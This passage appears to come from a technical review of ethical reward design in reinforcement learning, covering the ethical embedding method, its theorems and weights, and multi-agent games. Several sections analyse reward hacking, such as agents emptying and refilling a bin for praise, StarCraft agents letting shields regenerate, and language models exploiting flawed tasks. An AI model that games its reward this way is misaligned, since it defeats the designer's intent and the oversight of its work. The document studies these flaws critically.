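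The proof does not depend on the size of the penalties. As long as an ethical policy exists, a penalty of 0.01 would lead to the same optimal policies as a penalty of 1,000, so the equal weighting of R_N and R_E makes no difference. Ignoring the gravity of violations makes no difference either, because an optimal policy commits none. The sizes do matter when the agent also has a goal of its own, because the ethical weight must then be large enough to outweigh the reward for that goal. They also matter while the agent is still learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which restates the construction, makes the guarantee depend on the agent approximating the optimal policy well enough. A policy can come very close to the highest return and still break a norm in some rare situation, because a rare violation hardly lowers the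 average return.

Everything else depends on the existence of an ethical policy. This condition is stronger than the principle that "ought" implies "can". An agent may be able to obey every norm, and so do everything it ought to, in an environment where it can earn the highest praise only by violating a norm. No policy then satisfies both equations, so the theorem does not apply.

This need not lead to bad behaviour. The agent that must give way to a neighbour and could also bin some garbage has no ethical policy. Under R_v, it still learns to give way first, because doing so returns 0.7, while binning the garbage first returns only 1 − 1 = 0.

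### When praise outweighs a violation

An invented case with slightly different numbers turns out worse. A norm prohibits a street-cleaning robot from entering a private garden. Behind the garden is a yard with a bin and three pieces of litter, and there is no other way in. The street is already clean. Entering the garden scores −1 and binning a piece of litter scores 1, so the signature meets the consistency constraint. The robot can enter the garden at the first step and bin one piece at each of the next three. With γ = 0.7, its options are:

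| Policy | V_N | V_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the street | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter and bin three pieces | −1 | 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 1.53 | 0.53 |

Staying in the street breaks no norm but collects no praise, and entering collects the most praise but breaks a norm, so neither policy is ethical by the definition. With R_v as its reward, the robot learns to trespass. Without discounting, the sum would favour trespassing even more clearly, by 2 to 0.

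If the yard had only one piece of litter, entering would have a return of −0.3 and the robot would stay out. It would also stay out if γ were below about 0.54, because the praise comes later than the penalty. Whether the robot enters therefore depends on the amount of litter and the discount factor, although neither has anything to do with the garden owner's right to keep robots out.

The remedy suggested earlier, comparing praise only among policies that break no norm, changes the definition to:

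V_N = 0 and V_E = the highest V_E among policies with V_N = 0

Staying in the street is now the ethical policy. In a finite environment, an ethical policy now exists whenever the agent can obey all the norms, which is much closer to the principle that "ought implies can". When the original condition holds, the same policies are ethical under both definitions.

R_v still favours trespassing under the repaired definition, so the reward must change too. One option is a larger penalty. If no score exceeds 1, the discounted praise an agent can collect from any moment on totals at most 1/(1 − γ). A penalty above this limit outweighs any praise gained through a violation, as long as the agent always has a way to continue without one. The limit is 3.33 for γ = 0.7 but 100 for γ = 0.99, so a patient agent needs a much larger penalty than an impatient one. The 2020 settings, a penalty of 10 and a bonus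 of 10, would not have kept the robot out of the garden either, because they have the same ratio as 1 and 1. The alternatives are to treat compliance and praise as separate objectives, with compliance ranked first, or to make the norms hard constraints.

A more radical solution is to drop praise. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) borrows the term "ethical policy" from the Barcelona group but counts a policy as ethical if it is optimal for a reward that only punishes violations. In a finite environment such a policy always exists, even when the agent cannot avoid breaking a norm, because some policy must receive the least punishment. However, this definition no longer distinguishes the regimented policy in the public civility game from the one that takes the garbage to the bin.

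### Getting paid for cleaning up

Praise can also create a bad incentive for an agent that breaks no norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate that an agent in their 2020 experiments collects an undiscounted reward of about 25 on a day when it puts the garbage in a bin, but at most 17 on a day when no garbage blocks its way, so it earns more when somebody has littered. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create messes on purpose.

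The agents in the public civility game cannot do this, because nothing they do produces garbage or takes it out of a bin. But suppose an agent could take garbage back out for a score of 0, and the day had no time limit. Binning garbage still scores 10, arriving at the destination scores 20, and every step that ends elsewhere scores −1. Once the agent has binned the garbage, it can leave for its destination or stay and keep emptying and refilling the bin. Staying for ever is worth about 10.4. Leaving is worth 13 if the destination is two steps away but only 8.1 if it is three steps away, so the agent leaves in the first case and stays in the second.

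If the agent had no destination and only R_v counted, it would always stay, emptying and refilling the bin. Doing so breaks no norm and collects the most praise, so it is by definition the ethical policy, and the soundness theorem guarantees that an optimal agent will follow it. The theorem still holds, but the signature is mistaken in assigning praise to an act that is good only because it removes a mess.

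Trained agents find such loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in the video game StarCraft II, rewarded for damaging enemies, let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. Language models also exploit flawed tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%.

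Research on reward shaping explains when this can happen. Shaping adds rewards to guide an agent while it learns, usually towards a goal it would otherwise take too long to find. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use the example of a bicycle that loses 1 at each step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. The bicycle now earns 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has earned more than the 100 at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles around its starting point because they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away.

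R_E has the same flaw because it drops negative scores. Suppose that the signature gave taking garbage out of a bin a score of −1, without prohibiting it. If the reward included this score, the agent would lose 1 by taking the garbage out and gain 1 by putting it back a step later. Discounting reduces that gain to γ, so the round trip would never produce a net gain. But R_E uses max(0, −1), which is 0, so the agent loses nothing by taking the garbage out and still gains by putting it back.

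Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. One assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the step from s to s′. Adding F never changes which policies are optimal. Any other addition, apart from simply rescaling the reward, can change them unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. The reason is that the potentials cancel out along the way. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, single steps in a loop may still earn a positive reward, but the discounted sum of these rewards is the same for every policy that starts from the same state, so no policy gains by going round.

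One could apply this to civility by setting Φ to 1 while the garbage is in a bin and to 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.7, the agent receives 0.7 for putting the garbage in, −0.3 for every later step with the garbage in the bin, and −1 for taking it out. An agent that bins the garbage and leaves it there gets 0.7 − 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.49 + …) = 0. An agent that puts it in and takes it out again at the next step gets 0.7 − 0.7 × 1 = 0. The agent cannot exploit this reward, but the reward also gives it no reason to use the bin. An agent whose individual reward favours pushing the garbage at its neighbour will go on doing so. An ethical reward is meant to change which policy is optimal, so it cannot be of the safe kind, and the designer has to look for loopholes case by case.

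One precaution is to praise the agent only once for each piece of garbage. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers. This is a drawback in reward shaping, but an ethical reward needs to change the agent's preferences. Since the reward may depend only on the current state and action, the state has to record which pieces have already earned praise, and each additional piece doubles the number of possible records. Even then, a robot that can tear up a newspaper could create new litter to earn more praise.

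Rewarding a clean street instead of the act of cleaning would remove the incentive to make a mess, but the formalism has no way to score states. It would also give a robot that judges the street through its camera an incentive to avoid seeing messes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes.

Within the formalism, the way to stop an agent from repeatedly emptying and refilling a bin is to add another norm. If that norm prohibits taking garbage out of bins, the 2022 version gives the agent a penalty of 1 for removing a piece and a reward of only 0.7 for putting it back at the next step, so doing this one piece at a time no longer brings a net gain. But if the robot can tip over a bin that holds three pieces, it receives a single penalty of 1 and then rewards of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343 for putting them back. The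 total is 0.53, the same as for trespassing in the garden.

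## Weighting ethics against the agent's own goal

The ethical reward R_v = R_N + R_E competes with the individual reward, written R₀, whenever the agent also has a task. Ethical embedding combines the two by multiplying the ethical reward by a weight w and adding it to the individual reward:

R₀ + w (R_N + R_E)

Rodríguez Soto explains the idea with a simplified civility game. Arriving early earns the agent 10 and arriving late earns 5. The agent can throw the garbage at its neighbour and arrive early, with an ethical reward of −1, or take it to the bin and arrive late, with an ethical reward of 1. If the ethical reward is multiplied by a weight w, the agent prefers the bin when 5 + w > 10 − w, so w must be above 2.5. In a larger problem the agent makes many choices in sequence, and the designer needs a systematic way to find the weight.

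### The embedding problem

An environment may have several ethical policies, and some may be bad at the task. For example, an agent could take the garbage to the bin and then wander for the rest of the day. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore call a policy ethical-optimal if it has the highest individual return of all ethical policies. The embedding problem is to find the smallest w for which every optimal policy under the combined reward is ethical-optimal.

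This definition puts ethics strictly first, so no gain at the task can make up for any loss of ethical return. Suppose the hospital robot's only norm prohibits entering the ward. If it tries the side door and finds it locked, it has to go through the ward, so the only policy that is sure to comply is to wait forever. With the unrounded returns, the robot prefers waiting to trying the door once w exceeds about 27. The embedding would set w above this threshold, and the robot would never deliver the parcel to the pharmacy. Many people would accept some risk of waking the patients, but the formalism allows this only if the designer changes the norm.

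### Weighted sums and the convex hull

Adding up returns with fixed weights, called linear scalarisation, has a practical advantage over other ways of combining objectives. The designer can put the weight into the reward, and the agent can then learn with ordinary Q-learning. This works because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same total as adding up each kind of reward separately and then weighting the two returns. With a non-linear function, the two procedures usually give different results.

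Plotted against w, a policy's combined return is a straight line that equals the individual return when w is 0 and has the ethical return as its slope. The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one weight. In the hospital, all three policies are on the hull. Going through the ward is best for weights up to about 4, trying the side door is best from there to about 27, and waiting is best above that.

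A policy can be in the Pareto set but not on the hull. If trying the side door had a delivery return of 4 instead of 11.1, it would still be quieter than going through the ward and deliver more than waiting. But it would beat the ward only for weights above about 19 and waiting only for weights below about 14, so a designer who wanted this compromise could not make it optimal by adjusting w. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) stress this limit of linear weights in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. The limit does not affect ethical embedding, because an ethical-optimal policy has the steepest line and therefore scores highest once w is large enough.

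### Finding the weight

The algorithm first computes the hull with Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration starts with rough estimates of the best expected return from each state, then repeatedly recalculates each one from the estimates for the states that can follow, until the numbers settle. Unlike Q-learning, it requires the transition probabilities in advance. Convex Hull Value Iteration keeps a set of return vectors for each state instead of one number, and after each recalculation it discards the vectors that are not best for any weight.

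From the hull, the algorithm takes the two points with the highest ethical returns. Let the higher one have individual return V₀ and ethical return V_v, and let the runner-up have V₀′ and V_v′. They tie at

w = (V₀′ − V₀) / (V_v − V_v′)

and any larger weight solves the problem. If the agent can start in several states, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each and takes the largest result.

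The two points are enough because the best line changes to steeper and steeper ones as w grows, so the last change is always from the second-steepest line on the hull to the steepest. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove this in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They also state that computing a hull with n policies takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. They save some of this time by leaving out weights the embedding cannot use.

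One could also give norms and praise separate weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) starts from this more general form and proves that a single shared weight is enough as long as an ethical policy exists.

### The public civility game, worked out

In the single-agent game of 2022, the hull consists of three policies:

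| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | from 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The limits in the last column follow from two equations:

4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 3.24 / 0.62 ≈ 5.2

1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

A designer who compared only the unethical and the ethical policy would find that they tie at a weight of about 5.5, and might choose a weight of 6. The agent would then learn the regimented policy, which might suit someone who thinks that good deeds should be optional.

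The value 7 can be derived from the agent's arrival times. The individual returns fit an agent that arrives at the sixth step under the ethical policy and, under the regimented policy, at the fifth step on half of the days and at the sixth on the other half. On a day when the two policies differ, the regimented agent reaches its destination at the fifth step and gets 20. The ethical agent uses that step to put the garbage in the bin, which gives it −1 + w, and arrives one step later, which adds 0.7 × 20 = 14. Counted from the fifth step, the two returns are equal when −1 + w + 14 = 20, which gives w = 7.

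The weight therefore equals the reward the agent loses by arriving one step late. If arriving earned 200, the weight would be 200 − (−1 + 140) = 61. With the original arrival reward and γ = 0.99, it would be 1.2. The weight also depends on the scale of the ethical reward. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used ethical rewards of 10 and −10 in the same game and found limits of 0.52 and 0.7. (The 2022 paper gives the final weight as 0.71 in one place, apparently a leftover from that version.) A weight of 7 is therefore weak evidence of how much a designer cares about civility.

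Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the result with a weight of 7.1, because at exactly 7 the regimented policy is just as good as the ethical one. They trained a Q-learning agent for 5,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.8 and γ = 0.7. It learned to take the garbage to the bin, and its individual and ethical returns settled at 0.59 and 0.24 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

### Why a large enough weight exists

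According to the 2022 completeness theorem, if a finite Markov decision process has at least one ethical policy, the algorithm returns a reward under which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

The proof that a suitable weight exists works by eliminating unethical policies. An unethical policy's ethical return falls short of the maximum by some amount δ, and its individual return may exceed that of the ethical-optimal policy by some amount D. Any weight above D/δ makes the unethical policy the worse of the two. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state), so D/δ has a largest value among the unethical ones, and a weight above that value eliminates them all. The remaining policies have the same ethical return, so their individual returns determine which is best.

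The argument can fail without finiteness. Suppose a robot passing a sleeping patient can choose any speed x from 0 to 1. Its individual reward is x, and its score for being considerate is 1 − x². The ethical choice is x = 0, but the weighted sum x + w(1 − x²) is highest at x = 1/(2w). With a weight of 10 the robot moves at a speed of 0.05, and with a weight of 100 at 0.005. No weight makes it stop, because a very small speed barely lowers the ethical score and still helps a little with the task.

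*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* states a similar result for a single reward that only punishes violations. There too, whether a suitable weight exists depends on whether an ethical policy exists.

To compute the hull, the designer must also know the transition probabilities. Convex Hull Value Iteration finds the ethical-optimal policy in the course of computing the hull, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy and skip the learning. The embedding is more useful when someone else controls the agent, or when the agent will keep learning after the designer has finished.

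### How small the weight should be

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight so that the new environment stays as similar as possible to the original, where the agent pursued only its own task. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes the aim as interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible.

Every weight above 7 leads to the same optimal policies, so a weight just above 7 gives the agent no more room for its own goal than a larger one. It also makes the ethical policy only slightly better than the regimented one. At 7.1, their combined returns are 2.294 and 2.282. Q-learning can detect this difference of 0.012 in this game because only Right's first move is random. If every step involved chance, a learning rate fixed at 0.8 would make the table entries fluctuate by much more than that. At a weight of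 14, the difference would be 0.84, 70 times as large. It would make sense to compute the smallest weight that works and then use a considerably larger one.

A thin margin is also risky when the designer has to estimate the transition probabilities. This was the case in the main test of the method outside the civility game, *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (Roselló-Marín and colleagues, 2022), which forms a chapter of Rodríguez Soto's thesis. A chatbot asks people about their experience while they play the video game Pong, and it should do so with respect, which here means not disturbing them when they are absorbed in the game. At each step it can ask a question or wait. Its rewards are:

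- individual: 1 for each valid answer
- normative: −2 for asking when the player is absorbed or when the answer turns out to be slow or invalid, and −2 for waiting when the player is not absorbed
- evaluative: 1 for a quick, valid answer obtained without disturbing the player

Roselló-Marín and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 500 runs of the game. The algorithm gave a limit of 0.492, and they set the weight to 0.5, less than 2% higher. If the estimates were slightly off, the true limit could be above the chosen weight.

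The chatbot still learned to ask most of its questions in the menus between levels. It also got valid answers to a larger share of its questions than a chatbot trained only on the individual reward. This second result is less impressive because the player was a simulation that was more likely to ignore or skip questions during play. The simulated player also never gives a valid answer in the starting menu, so the chatbot loses 2 there whether it asks or waits. Since no policy can avoid all penalties, no ethical policy exists under the 2022 definition. The 2021 definition is more lenient because it requires only the highest normative return that any policy can reach. The penalty for waiting is also hard to justify as a matter of respect, because it serves the survey rather than the player.

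### When the learner falls short

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and an agent that is still learning may not have found one. While it explores, it takes random actions, some of which may hurt people. The theorem also does not cover agents that use neural networks, which may never find an optimal policy even in a correctly designed environment.

Singh and colleagues trained such agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures such as cows is an easy way to get food. Each kill carried a penalty of 10, multiplied by the ethical weight. With a weight of 0.1, the agent lost 1 point for each kill, but they estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5, so the agent still killed in 76% of episodes. It averaged 35.3 points overall and 2.20 kills in the worst tenth of its episodes. Another agent, whose points counted only while it stayed within a limit of one kill per episode,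 scored 34.2 and averaged 1.04 kills in its worst tenth. An agent with a larger linear weight averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth, but its score fell to 32.9.

Singh and colleagues argue that looking at averages is not enough, because good episodes cannot make up for harm done in bad ones. An ethical policy does not have this problem, because an expected normative return of zero means that the agent breaks no norm in any episode. But if a learner's return ends up slightly below zero, the average does not show whether the learner commits a few violations in many episodes or many violations in a few.

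### When the specification is wrong

The embedding enforces whatever the signature rewards, even when the signature is mistaken. For the agent that can empty and refill a bin forever, doing so is the ethical policy, and the algorithm searches for a weight that makes this policy optimal. If the agent has just binned the garbage and is two steps from its destination, any weight above about 11.9 makes it stay at the bin. A weight chosen by hand might have let the agent reach its destination, but the algorithm raises the weight until the agent never goes there.

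Rodríguez Soto considers the related objection that a policy collecting 95% of the possible ethical reward should also count as ethical. He replies that if some good actions are optional, the designer should leave them out of the specification. This avoids excessive demands, but it also removes the agent's incentive to do those actions when they interfere with its own goal. The designer has to choose between making the agent do a good deed however much it interferes with that goal and giving no reward for the deed at all.

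### Shaping the environment instead of the agent

Most work in this field tries to improve the agent's learning algorithm. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, for example, learn separate tables for their task and for compliance and weigh the entries when they choose an action. The Barcelona group instead changes the rewards the agent's environment provides. Rodríguez Soto argues that this lets the agent use the simplest algorithms, that the designer does not need to control how the agent learns, and that the agent does not have to care about ethics, because ethical behaviour is in its own interest. He took the idea partly from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules and incentives for people whose preferences the designer cannot change.

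Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that people's moral behaviour depends heavily on their environment. The comparison is loose, because Gigerenzer argues that people follow rules of thumb and do not maximise anything, whereas the guarantee requires an agent that maximises its reward exactly.

The approach would help most with agents that belong to someone else, but it is least convincing for them. Such an agent already has a reward function, and adding ethical rewards to the environment has no effect unless that function includes them. Fines and payments might work, as they do in mechanism design, but the designer would need to know the agent's reward function to set them. If the owner of an agent in the civility game valued its arrival at 200 and the designer assumed 20, a weight of 7.1 would not stop the agent from throwing garbage at its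 neighbour.

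## Several agents learning together

In the single-agent civility game, Right follows a fixed routine and only Left learns, but most agents will have to share their surroundings with others that also learn. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) argues that even a fully ethical agent would have to work with others that may have different ethical preferences or ignore ethics. Learning is also technically harder with several agents, because the best policy for one depends on the behaviour of the others, which changes as they learn.

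### Markov games and Nash equilibria

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents. In each state, all agents choose their actions at the same time. The combination of actions determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent's expected return depends on the policies of all the agents, which together form a joint policy.

If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, they become part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its optimal policy in that process is its best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Every finite Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but some have several, and an equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

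### Sequential moral dilemmas

In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defined a sequential moral dilemma as a Markov game that meets two conditions for a given moral value:

- There is a joint policy in which every agent follows an ethical policy.
- There is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one agent does not.

Ethical behaviour is therefore possible, but agents that pursue only their own rewards may settle on other behaviour, as in the public civility game. The table gives the expected return from the individual reward, Left's first and then Right's, averaged over the six places where the garbage can start.

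| | Right is ethical | Right is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Left is ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left is unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

When an agent switches from the ethical to the unethical policy, it gains 1.08 and its neighbour loses 0.93, whichever policy the neighbour follows. The only equilibrium in the table is therefore the one where both agents follow the unethical policy.

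Each agent's return is 0.15 lower when both are civil than when neither is. The situation therefore differs from the social dilemmas it resembles, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which agents who pursue their own benefit all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Even an agent that cared about its neighbour's return as much as its own would throw the garbage, because the two returns add up to 10.90 if neither agent is civil, 10.75 if one is, and 10.60 if both are. Making the agents less selfish, a common remedy for social dilemmas, would not help.

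The result depends on the damage from being hit, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set to 3. If the neighbour's loss grows in proportion to the damage, damage above about 3.5 would turn the game into an ordinary social dilemma. The individual rewards also leave out the benefit of a clean street. Still, the example supports their main point that a moral value can require something the agents' own rewards do not favour, even collectively. They address this by adding the ethical reward to each agent's individual reward, which changes the game.

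### When ethical behaviour pays

The added rewards solve the dilemma if they make every equilibrium ethical. A sufficient condition is that, for every agent i,

min Vᵢ(ethical best response to π₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) > max Vᵢ(unethical policy, ρ₋ᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the agent's expected return including the ethical rewards, and π₋ᵢ and ρ₋ᵢ stand for any policies the other agents might follow. The left side is the highest return the agent can guarantee itself with an ethical policy, whatever the others do. The right side is the highest return it can get from an unethical policy when the others act in the way that helps it most. If the left side is larger, an unethical policy is never a best response, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

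In the civility game, the ethical policy yields 4.37 in its worst case and the unethical policy yields 6.38 in its best, so the ethical rewards have to close a gap of 2.01. An equilibrium requires less, because an ethical policy only has to beat an unethical one against the same neighbour, and that gap is 1.08. With the stricter condition, however, the designer needs to check only one inequality per agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the penalty and the praise to 10 and note that many other values would work. But they compare only the two policies in the table, which leaves out the regimented policy. That policy also counts as unethical and never incurs the penalty, so the praise alone has to make the ethical policy better.

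They also conclude that any sequential moral dilemma can be solved this way, which is too strong. Suppose there are two pieces of garbage in the street. If the other agent bins both, an ethical agent earns no praise. If the other agent leaves both, an agent that bins one piece and ignores the second is unethical but still earns praise. Raising the praise increases only the right side of the inequality, and a penalty has no effect because ignoring garbage breaks no norm. A 2022 workshop paper by the same team, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, acknowledges that the multi-agent embedding problem has no solution in some games.

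### What the norm and the score each contribute

In the 2020 experiment, the norm alone stopped the violence, and adding the score sent all the garbage to a bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues let the two agents learn independently for 3,000 episodes and then observed them for 1,000 more. They also recorded where the rest of the garbage ended up:

| Reward | Still in the way | Pushed aside | In a bin |
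|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| With the norm | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| With the norm and the score | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The average trip lengthened by 0.40 ticks, of which the norm accounts for 0.37 and the score for 0.03. The score added little to trip length because it mostly settled a choice the agents were indifferent to, as the equal shares of 45% show. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that praise can motivate a real sacrifice.

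The agents' rewards levelled off at the highest values Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had calculated, so the researchers infer that the agents reached an equilibrium. Q-learning theory does not guarantee an equilibrium here, because each agent's environment keeps changing while the other learns.

### One ethical weight for all agents

In the 2020 solution, the designer has to find suitable penalties and praise. The later multi-agent embedding instead computes an ethical weight by reducing the problem to several single-agent ones. It first finds an ethical policy for each agent. Then it holds all agents but one to their ethical policies, uses the single-agent algorithm to find the weight that the remaining agent needs, and repeats this for every agent. Finally, it applies the largest of these weights to all agents.

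In the civility game, with ethical rewards of 10 and −10, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that Left needs a weight of 0.49 and Right 0.7. The weights differ because Right's destination is one cell nearer. Taking the garbage to the bin delays either agent by one step, which reduces Right's return by 1.68 but Left's by only 0.7 × 1.68 = 1.18, because Left's later arrival is discounted more heavily. With a weight of 0.71 each, both agents learned to use the bin.

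In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) use a common weight because they consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for ethical behaviour. They also state the guarantee in terms of dominant policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. If each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do and, among ethical policies, also best for its own task, then some weight makes all these policies dominant. An agent can learn a dominant policy without predicting the others' behaviour, so the guarantee would hold even if the other agents ignored ethics.

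The computed weight is large enough only if the weight an agent needs when everyone else behaves ethically is also enough when they do not. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where a few agents can do what ethics requires of the group, as when one passer-by rescues a drowning child. No general method exists for testing whether a game has dominant equilibria, so the designer has to argue case by case that it does.

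The 2023 theorem is also weaker than the workshop paper's guarantee that every Nash equilibrium would be ethical, because it guarantees only that at least one dominant equilibrium is ethical.

### The gathering game

To illustrate the theory, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapted a well-known game about collecting apples. Two agents move around a grid of 3 by 4 cells, three of which grow apples. An empty apple cell refills with a probability of 5% per step. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, but if both step onto the same apple, the more efficient one, Agent 2, always gets it. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out. The moral value is beneficence, and the rewards are:

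- individual: −1 for every step with fewer than 10 apples, 1 for gathering an apple, −1 for donating one
- normative: −1 for taking from the box with 10 or more apples
- evaluative: 0.7 for donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room

A donation reduces the donor's reward by 1 and adds 0.7w, so it increases the donor's immediate reward only if the weight w is above 1.43. The embedding gave somewhat larger weights. For example, when the box could hold five apples, Agent 2 needed a weight of 1.6 and Agent 1 needed 2.6. After 60,000 training episodes, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each setting. The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 if both agents have the same number of apples to 1 if one has them all.

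| Setting | Weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples in box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Agent 1 survives here because of the score. No norm obliges anyone to donate, and a norm against taking too much can't help if the box is empty. In the civility game, by contrast, the norm prevented harm. Which component matters more therefore depends on how the designer classifies the actions. This signature treats saving a life as supererogatory, which many people would dispute when the rescuer has apples to spare.

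The falling Gini ratio makes larger boxes look more beneficial than they are. A box that holds one apple is enough to keep both agents alive, and larger boxes make the agents more equal mainly by taking apples from both. With the largest box, the agents have 27 apples between them instead of 43, and another 15 lie in the box, where neither agent may take them because both already have enough.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tested agents that handle the two objectives themselves and rank one strictly above the other. When these agents put ethics first, both survived, although Agent 2 collected about five fewer apples than under the embedding. When they put their own goal first, only Agent 2 survived. The argument for building ethics into the reward is that a designer who does not control the agents cannot choose their ranking.

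But the game does not meet the theorem's conditions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that an agent collects the most praise by donating its surplus until the box is full. However, an agent with plenty of apples can then keep taking one out and donating it again. Each round breaks the norm and earns another 0.7, while an agent that obeys the norm earns nothing more unless someone in need takes an apple from the box. No policy both obeys the norm and collects the most praise, so by the formal definition there is no ethical policy.

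The agents behaved well anyway because the penalty happens to exceed the praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so one round has an ethical return of −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44. They claim that any other positive amount of praise, such as 2.34, would lead to the same behaviour. But with praise of 2.34, a round would return −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87, and with a large enough weight the agents would keep taking apples out of the box and putting them back.

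### Approximate embedding

The exact process is too slow for larger games. Even on the small grid, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to simplify the apple counts to cut the number of states from more than 5 million to 18,432. The approximate ethical embedding process replaces tables with neural networks and the exact calculation with repeated training. This makes larger games feasible but removes the exact process's guarantee.

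| | Exact embedding | Approximate embedding |
|---|---|---|
| What agents can see | the whole state | possibly only their surroundings |
| Ethically dominant policies | required | not required |
| Learning algorithm | must find a best response, as Q-learning does for a single learner | no such requirement |
| Equilibrium | exact | approximate |
| Ethical weight | the exact minimum | an estimate |
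| Guarantee of ethical behaviour | yes, if the conditions hold | none |

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, tested one version on a map of 16 by 32 cells with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent saw only an area of 9 by 9 cells and needed 15 apples. They first trained the agents with a weight of 10, which was meant to be more than enough, and used the resulting behaviour as a reference. Then they trained them with a weight of 0 and calculated at what weight each agent would do equally well under the two joint policies. For Agent 5, one of the efficient agents, the equation was

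−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

which gives a weight of about 2.5. They added a small margin and trained the agents again with 2.6. All five agents survived in every simulation, compared with none of the simulations at weight 0, and no agent broke the norm in 1,000 simulations.

The equation compares Agent 5's return when everyone behaves ethically with its return when nobody does. It does not test whether Agent 5 would gain by changing its policy alone, which determines whether a joint policy is an equilibrium. The calculated weight is therefore only a candidate, and the evidence for it comes from the training run that follows. That run does not show that 2.6 is close to the minimum, because Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried no weight between 0 and 2.6.

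A second version, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), searches for the weight more systematically. It obtains the reference from an algorithm that ranks ethics strictly above the individual goal. It then repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 10, each time training the agents with the midpoint as the weight. If the agents' total ethical return is within 4 of the reference, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half.

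They applied this to two games with five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and more than 10⁶⁴ states. An efficient agent had an 85% chance of getting an apple it reached, and an inefficient one had a 15% chance. To check the weights, they trained a new set of agents that learned independently of one another.

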